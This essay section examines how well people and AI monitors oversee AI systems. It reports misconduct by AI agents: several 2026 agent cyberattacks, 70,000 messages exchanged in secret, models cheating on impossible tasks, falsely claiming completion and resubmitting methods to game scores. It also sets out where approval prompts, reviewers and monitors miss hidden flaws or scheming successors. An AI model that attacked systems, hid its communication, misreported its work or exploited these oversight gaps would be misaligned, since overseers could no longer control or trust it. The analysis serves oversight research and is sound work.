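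All this depends on experts being right about their own fields. If each expert wrongly says no in 10% of the cases where the answer is in their field, the AI that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right only 64% of the time, because the formula multiplies every error in q by K − 1. A search that keeps the highest-scoring designs would favour any that shared the experts' blind spots. The method also needs a list of options that contains the right answer, so it can't be used for most questions about values or for diseases that nobody has described yet.

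### A model in a person's place

It is still unclear whether a weaker model is a good substitute for a person in the debate experiments. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge and the solver had similar architectures and training data, and Elasky and colleagues used two models from the same developer in each pair. This could bias the results in either direction. A judge that shares the solver's blind spots will miss errors that a person would notice, but it may also follow the solver's reasoning more easily than a person could.

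Different tricks probably work on models and people, too. Few people would accept a mathematical solution because it contained a note saying that the judge was convinced. Models, on the other hand, don't get tired or worry about looking foolish in front of colleagues. Carro and colleagues found that the same kind of debate made people more accurate and some models less accurate, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

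The DeepMind judge also never changed during training, so a trick that worked once could keep working. People who kept seeing the same odd phrase in every solution might discuss it and recognize the trick. Burns and colleagues noted, however, that human errors may be particularly easy for future models to imitate, because those models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. A student model might therefore reproduce its human supervisors' mistakes even if it would ignore the peculiar mistakes of a small model.

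The gaps in ability were also modest. The DeepMind solver scored slightly below its judge at the start and about eight points above it at the end. A judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems can often check an answer by working out the problem itself, which a person overseeing a superhuman engineer couldn't do.

The experiments also did not test a system that had learned to deceive for its own reasons. Kenton and colleagues did instruct some solvers to give wrong answers, but the solvers soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more votes. The researchers describe this as a relatively mild test.

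All of these judges were checking facts. A small model would be a worse substitute for a person deciding how much flood risk to accept for a good harvest, because the model would lose nothing if the crop were flooded.

Using a weaker model in place of a human judge may not matter if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues suggest they could. The experiment would then be a small version of the actual process. It would still help to know how far the results apply to people. A cheap first test would be to show people the wrong solutions that the model judge accepted and count how many they accept too.

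## Human oversight observed at work

People who oversee AI at work do it for months, often on top of another job, and almost everything they check is fine. Those who judge answers in an experiment usually finish within an hour or two and know that someone is scoring them. Long before AI agents existed, researchers on automation found that people are bad at long stretches of monitoring in which little goes wrong, and that this work can weaken the skills they need for it.

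### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. Much of the remaining work is watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An operator who seldom runs the process by hand also gets worse at running it, so better automation leaves the operator less practiced when it fails.

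Bainbridge also came close to the later argument about trust. She wrote that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, the person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She was writing about industrial plants, where nobody had trained the computers to make their decisions seem acceptable.

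Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A milder, related error is failing to notice a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this error in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Students who had only their instruments responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students with an automated aid, which usually flagged such events, responded correctly to 59% of them when the aid did not flag them.

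Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

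There is less evidence on loss of skill, but some of it comes from real work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered 1,443 examinations and had no control group, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

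Pilots seem to lose some skills and keep others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Those who did worse on these tasks also reported that their minds wandered more when the automation was flying. This suggests that overseers may keep their skills if they keep following the work, although that relies heavily on their attention.

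Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the person and the AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 41st. Combining them gained 0.46 standard deviations where the people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. So a person with the final say may well lower the average quality of decisions once the AI is the more accurate of the two. An overseer who spoils a few good decisions might still be worth having if they stop one disaster, but whether they would has to be tested.

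### Whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at it

In a paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and go further than she did. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents uses up or wears away the attention, scepticism and expertise it requires.

Some studies link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Other research found that experienced developers assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Developers have also complained in public that supervising coding agents is stultifying.

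This research supports part of the claim. It is good evidence that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents, and reasonable evidence that people who hand over a task get worse at it. But most of it concerns people using AI to do something, and writing an essay with a chatbot isn't much like checking a chatbot's essay for errors. The two roles do overlap for people who use coding agents, since they also oversee them. The full claim is a plausible extrapolation from research on related subjects. Establishing it would require measuring how many errors the same overseers catch before and after months of supervising, ideally with a comparison group who supervise in some other way.

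Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer trains on those approvals, the next version produces more such plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. In RLHF, this means the reward model learns to favor what tired people approve. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't claim that anyone has measured it in a deployed system.

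They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people learned to be wary of search results. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow a multi-step plan as it runs. Records of what users do as they gain experience can help settle whether people will adapt.

### Clicking "approve"

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic attributes such high approval rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

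A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them, and a rise from 93% could mean that the agent has improved. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests. But reviewing a plan also lets users say what they want, which they already know, while reviewing a command requires them to check what it will do.

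Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, if each decision were independent, people would let through about six dangerous commands for every one they caught.

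The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster to click from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

These people weren't working on their own projects, and someone who could lose their own database might have looked harder. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad, because it published the results when it made an automated check the default. Still, 13.6% is too far from an adequate safeguard for either factor to explain the difference.

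Many users no longer see permission requests. In June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules to let shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how oversight changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from authorising every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That would be a sensible adaptation, and it counts against the simple explanation that people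 just stop caring.

The reasons for interrupting make it less reassuring. In 32% of cases, people wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. They were mostly trying to get work done. The interruptions show that users notice when an agent isn't being useful, which is easier than noticing that it is doing something dangerous on the way to a useful result.

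Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habits when supervising agents. They recalled becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may only reflect time pressure. Several participants also described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the folders they were allowed to use, so a permission request wouldn't have caught the extra actions.

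### Twice as much code to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

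The company reached its target after ten months. By then it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as the work of AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
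| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share that people approved without writing anything stayed at about 50%. These percentages understate the change because the total had tripled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to 99, while the number with a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65. So people were doing more careful review than before, but the number of pull requests had grown much faster.

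The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for thorough review and approved the rest without comment. This would be an example of limited throughput, one of the bottlenecks that Voudouris and colleagues list.

The effect on quality is less clear. The share of changes later undone stayed flat, and so did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the silent approvals had never prevented much, or the AI reviewers were catching what people used to catch. But these measures are coarse. They miss many defects, are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain, and depend on someone noticing that a change was bad. They therefore provide almost no evidence about whether reviewers would catch a deliberately hidden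 flaw.

This was one company, unusually enthusiastic about AI, that set no limit on what its engineers could spend on it. Open-source projects show a similar but more complicated trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change. The rate was about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared once the study corrected for who contributed the changes, so it may reflect the contributors' habits more than the AI. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%.

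Reviewers sometimes scrutinize AI's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds add to reviewers' work. They may mean that reviewers check more carefully when the author is less reliable, as one would hope, or that the AI's code needed more correcting.

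Reviewers increasingly use AI to get through that load. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. The survey doesn't support the idea that this solves the problem of volume. Using AI this way also means that many overseers now see the work through an AI-written account of it.

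### Finding out after the fact

Developers sometimes rely on ordinary oversight when they argue that a model is safe, as Google DeepMind did in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company claimed that people under its normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a misaligned AI under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

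*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) looked for the evidence behind that claim. The safety case labelled it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or data. They found only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient, which they call an intuitive analogy. Their counterexample is Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. That was an accident, and sabotage might have been harder to get past the firm's staff, but a single bad change got through and did great damage without anyone trying to hide it.

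The incidents of 2026 include a few examples of ordinary oversight of AI agents. They can't show how often such oversight fails, because dangerous actions that someone stops rarely make the news.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, so the attack didn't end because someone at OpenAI had recognised it.

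METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so their overseers had no reason to expect such messages. A person reading one every ten seconds would have needed nearly five 40-hour weeks to read them all.

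OpenAI took longer to learn of another case, in which its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June and the company found out in August. Being able to intervene at any moment was no use during those two months, because the company didn't know there was anything to intervene in. Anthropic has argued that good oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters, and these cases suggest that the hard part is knowing when it does.

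Human review did work in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where a software maintainer refused malicious code. Maintainers have an advantage that OpenAI's staff lacked, because a proposed change does nothing until someone accepts it, and they can take as long as they like to review it. But one refusal doesn't show that maintainers are reliable. In 2024 an attacker who had spent over two years earning a volunteer maintainer's trust got a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems. Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered it because logging in to his computer was taking half a second too long.

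On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. According to the summary of the complaint in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the courts may eventually decide how much oversight a developer owes the public.

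### Better screens, rotation and training

One objection is that the job has been badly designed, so these results don't show how well people could oversee AI under better conditions. Better interfaces, shorter shifts and proper training might fix many of the problems. Each has been tested, though few of the tests involve AI agents.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of an interface. It studies actions that look harmless on their own. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. An ordinary approval request would show an approved recipient and an unremarkable filename, but not that the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier.

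Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, decided whether to approve 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
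| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Going from the first screen to the last cut harmful approvals by more than half. Most of the reduction came from giving people more information. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens did equally badly, with seven harmful approvals out of 30 each. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

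The better screen also took twice as long. For someone who gets 100 requests a day, 17 extra seconds per request adds up to 28 minutes. A person might spend that willingly for a week and then go back to clicking through.

Another reason to doubt that the 24.2% would hold at work is that half of the requests in this study were harmful, so participants had good cause to stay suspicious. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a session. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

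Planting errors for overseers to find would make the work less monotonous and reveal who has stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice and suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback improved detection when targets became rare again. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring staff this way is a form of surveillance, and that any measure of overseers is subject to Goodhart's law. Overseers might get good at spotting the planted errors, which would probably resemble one another more than real ones do.

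In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals by having people watch a pointer move around a blank dial and report when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, but alternating half-hours of work and rest prevented the decline. Rotating the people who oversee AI agents in this way would help only with the part of the problem that comes from fatigue, which was the smaller part for Anthropic's testers.

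Results for training are mixed. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias before a simulated flight. The training made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the automation had not flagged. Crews of two did no better than people working alone on either measure.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but think tools can't make up for long sessions or ensure that the right person has the job. They want overseers to write down their own view before seeing the AI's, as Shi and colleagues also suggest, and to sometimes do the underlying work unaided to stay in practice. They would also separate the overseer's role from that of anyone who gains when the AI's work is approved. That separation would rule out the usual arrangement with coding agents, where the person who has to approve a command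 is also the one waiting for the program. They propose using many such measures together, but nobody has yet tested the combination on people supervising agents. Bainbridge thought it might be the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, decide not to use the system in a particular case, reverse its outputs, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. If the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally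 confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this binds anyone yet, because lawmakers delayed the duties for high-risk systems in the summer of 2026. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets a job or a university place, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

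Most AI agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but many aren't high-risk. Most of the evidence about how people oversee agents comes from coding agents, and Article 14's human oversight requirements will usually not apply to these because writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

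Where Article 14 does apply, people can probably meet some of its demands more fully than others. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A short course can achieve that, and the flight experiments suggest that such a course would reduce one kind of error but not the other. The rule of two depends on the second person adding a real check. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous cases independently, together they would catch about 25%, but Skitka's crews didn't gain even that much from having a second person.

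The evidence casts most doubt on the demand that overseers spot anomalies, at least for fast systems that seldom go wrong. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier that provided a clear display, a manual and an approve button could therefore plausibly argue that it had made oversight possible, even if the people using them caught one serious error in seven. But the Act requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could insist on a test with real overseers. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion might pass such a test, as might an official with an hour for each case and the power to overrule the system.

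Stopping a system is the easiest of the overseer's duties because it takes little expertise. But the overseer has to know that the system needs to be stopped, and OpenAI only learned of an attack by its own agents a week after it ended.

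## Handing the oversight to AI systems

Many developers want AI systems to do most of the supervising, and eventually most of the research into aligning their successors, while people keep the final say. One reason is that an AI monitor could read 70,000 messages in an afternoon without getting bored. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to monitor other models' written reasoning before late 2025, and Anthropic has built agents that audit new models.

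### Why developers want to hand it over

People review at a fairly fixed rate, while the amount of AI work keeps growing. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, describes the consequences with a simple model. An agent makes r changes a day to a program, and a share f of them rest on out-of-date information about the project. People can read c changes a day, and they catch such a change with probability d when they read it. Once r exceeds c, the number that get through each day is

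f × (r − cd).

Suppose 20% of changes are doubtful, and reviewers can check 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the doubtful ones they check. At 100 changes a day, they catch 16 of the 20 doubtful ones. At 1,000 changes a day, 200 are doubtful, but reviewers still catch 16, so 184 get through.

Another reason to hand oversight to AI systems is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI systems may soon accelerate the development of more capable AI. He thinks there probably wouldn't be enough time to make those systems safe if the work still depended on a small number of slow humans.

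People may also lack the expertise to oversee AI systems. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led an alignment team at OpenAI, wrote that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Their team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Carlsmith argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the weaker system. He distinguishes building such a researcher from hand-off, the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. An automated researcher as good as the best human experts could still have human supervisors.

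Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that hand-off is probably the best option for a developer in a great hurry, but that it would pose huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

### Who checks the checker

Using AI as the overseer raises the question of trust again:

1. A worker AI writes a safety study that is too long and difficult for the developer's staff to check.
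2. The developer has another AI, the monitor, check it. The staff now depend on the monitor to find the errors and to report them.
3. To learn whether the monitor does this, somebody tests it, perhaps by planting errors in other studies. Somebody also has to choose the errors and decide what score is good enough.
4. If a third AI makes those choices, somebody has to judge the third AI.

However long the chain is, it ends with a person's judgement or with an AI that nobody has judged. So the argument that keeping a human in the loop delegates the problem of trust also applies to automated oversight. But automated oversight changes what the last person has to judge. Someone who can't check the study may still be able to count how many planted errors the monitor found.

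Carlsmith describes this as evaluating a process instead of its output. Someone who knows no string theory can still form a reasonable opinion of a textbook on it by finding out who wrote it and how experts received the last edition. But a process may work differently where nobody can check its output. A monitor that catches 300 planted errors can find the kinds of error that people think of planting, but it may miss other kinds.

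Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. They also knew of no consensus on how aligned it would need to be.

### Passing trust from one generation to the next

The usual reply to the regress is to start with an AI that people can still judge. In the plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines, developers first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1. If the evidence is good enough, they deploy Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on, with people doing less at each step. The developers hope that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can still assess it.

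Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, defends a chain of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments how it could ever get started, since people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones would first have to get an AI that can. For example, an organisation might hold an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong about AI risk, and its judges might keep giving the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the organisation thinks. Training an AI on those judges' verdicts would produce more such essays.

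Clymer's answer was to take small steps. Developers might train an AI to imitate a top researcher doing three months of work. Copies of that AI would build and check an imitation that can do six months of work, copies of that one would build and check one that can do twelve, and so on up to decades. Each system has to cope with only a small change. Clymer accepts that the people at the start couldn't control the systems at the end, because "each step in the chain requires trust". A system can supervise its successor on ordinary tasks, but it has to trust the successor to build the next one.

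Another commenter objected that many copies working for three months can't always replace one researcher working for six, since some reasoning has to happen in sequence. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had chosen it because it is easy to discuss. He expects developers to instead train AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers. They then have to hope that the AI will be just as reliable on alignment research, where the answers can't be checked.

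In a follow-up post, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Clymer supports that hope further. Graders would reward agents for how well they weigh evidence, on questions about which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers would then test whether the agents could make superhuman forecasts or rediscover research results withheld from their training. This is a sensible way to reduce the graders' bias. But Clymer says the approach won't work if the agents are seriously misaligned from the start, because they could reason well and still report whatever people want to hear.

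For the chain to hold, several things have to be true at every step:

- The current agent must be able to recognise a bad successor, including one that behaves well only during tests.
- It must report what it finds, even if people would prefer a different answer.
- The successor must be good at assessing the next agent as well as safe to use.
- The developer must have time to act on a failed check, and be willing to.

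(Demski's work on when one reasoner can trust another might eventually make some of these conditions precise.)

A chain of agents can survive some flaws if each agent repairs more than it adds. Suppose each new agent adds one unit of misalignment. If it also inherits half of its predecessor's misalignment, the total never exceeds two units. If it inherits all of its predecessor's misalignment, the total reaches 20 units after 20 generations. If the inherited part also grows by 20% each generation, the total reaches about 187 units.

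Redwood Research calls the favourable case a "Basin of Good Deference". Agents in this basin are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. It guesses that, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over rival projects, the agents would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. Much depends on the good start, because Redwood assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, which it considers a large part of the difficulty.

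It is also unclear what a developer should do after catching a scheming agent. A commenter on Clymer's post argued that training the agent not to show scheming thoughts would probably make it better at hiding them. Another suggested using the detector only to accept or reject finished models, so that training never rewards a model for fooling it. That is safer, but its reliability still depends on how many of the models are honest. If nine models in ten scheme, and the detector misses one schemer in 20 and never flags an honest model, 31% of the models that pass will be schemers.

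### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Agents that aren't scheming could still lead a developer to a badly mistaken conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls the final product of the research an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. That estimate depends on fuzzy judgements that reviewers can't reliably check.

Human researchers get such judgements wrong too, but the paper gives reasons to think that an agent's mistakes would be harder to catch. Training an agent for approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, and some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. The paper also cites coding results from current models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible tasks 45% of the time,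 and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Those failures were easy to detect because the experimenters knew the tasks were impossible.

The paper's other main concern is how to combine the evidence. Suppose an agent produces ten independent studies, and none finds any sign that its successor is scheming. Suppose also that an honest successor would always pass such a study and a scheming one would pass a third of the time. If you initially thought scheming was as likely as not, ten passes would reduce the probability of scheming to about one in 59,000.

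Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. There is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming successor would pass every time. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is

0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 4.8%,

or about one in 21. That is 2,800 times the figure for independent studies, although nobody has misreported a result. A thousand more studies that rely on the same theory would hardly change it. A single study that tested the theory, and reduced the chance that it is wrong to 1%, would bring the probability of scheming down to about 1%.

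The calculation is easy here because the shared assumption and its 5% are known. In practice, reviewers might not notice what the studies have in common, and agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions that none of them states. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, but would then have to trust its choice. The paper suggests having agents condense a body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new studies more carefully, but those studies might contain the same flaw as the originals.

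### What automated researchers have achieved

Automated researchers do well when their results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one of ten failures to reduce in a small open model. The failures included deception, caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents could use one another's results in their next attempts.

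A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would close half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks so that a method that failed to improve on even one got a total of zero. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

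For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, and the agents' figure was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

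A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Once people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks, the agents apparently didn't need people to suggest methods.

The agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code beforehand and confirmed the cases of cheating afterwards, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that the model doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

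One experiment resembled a step in the chain from Agent N to Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, and people had decided what the audit should cover.

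The study conflicts with *Automated alignment is harder than you think* less than the titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks so that they could measure progress, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The best alignment researchers might also have had better ideas than the study's participants. New or very rare failures may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents without a score to improve.

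Deciding what to measure seems harder to hand over. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create tests for AI research agents. Working alone, it produced a test that was too easy to reveal much, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. When a person told it in one sentence to test whether an AI can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's objection, Opus 5 scored 83. Giving the agent detailed instructions and a selection of sources lowered the score to 66, and the test still passed the researchers' automated quality checks. The score fell less, from 91 to 84, for a test about avoiding research ideas that have already failed.

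The 98 comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, so it isn't a close comparison. The results still fit those of Chen and colleagues if human advice currently matters more for choosing a goal than for reaching it. The Meta researchers expect the pattern to change as models improve.

### Fewer and larger decisions for people

If people can't judge every change, they could judge the rules that the changes must follow. In Gholinejad's proposal, people approve a project's main decisions and the agreements between its parts, and automated checks compare every change with them. These decisions are few and fairly stable, so people would have time to consider them properly. He also argues that "authority does not follow capability". An agent may predict the results of a decision better than any engineer and still have no right to make it, because the project's owners have to answer for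 the costs and risks.

Gholinejad labels this view as opinion and reports no measured benefit from the software he built on it. The proposal works best for rules that a program can apply. A program can check whether a plan fills a reservoir above 80% before May more easily than it can check whether the plan exposes the town to unreasonable danger. If an AI interprets the rule about danger, people have to trust its interpretation. But an agent that searches hard enough may also find a dangerous plan that obeys a precise rule, such as storing the extra water behind an older dam upstream.

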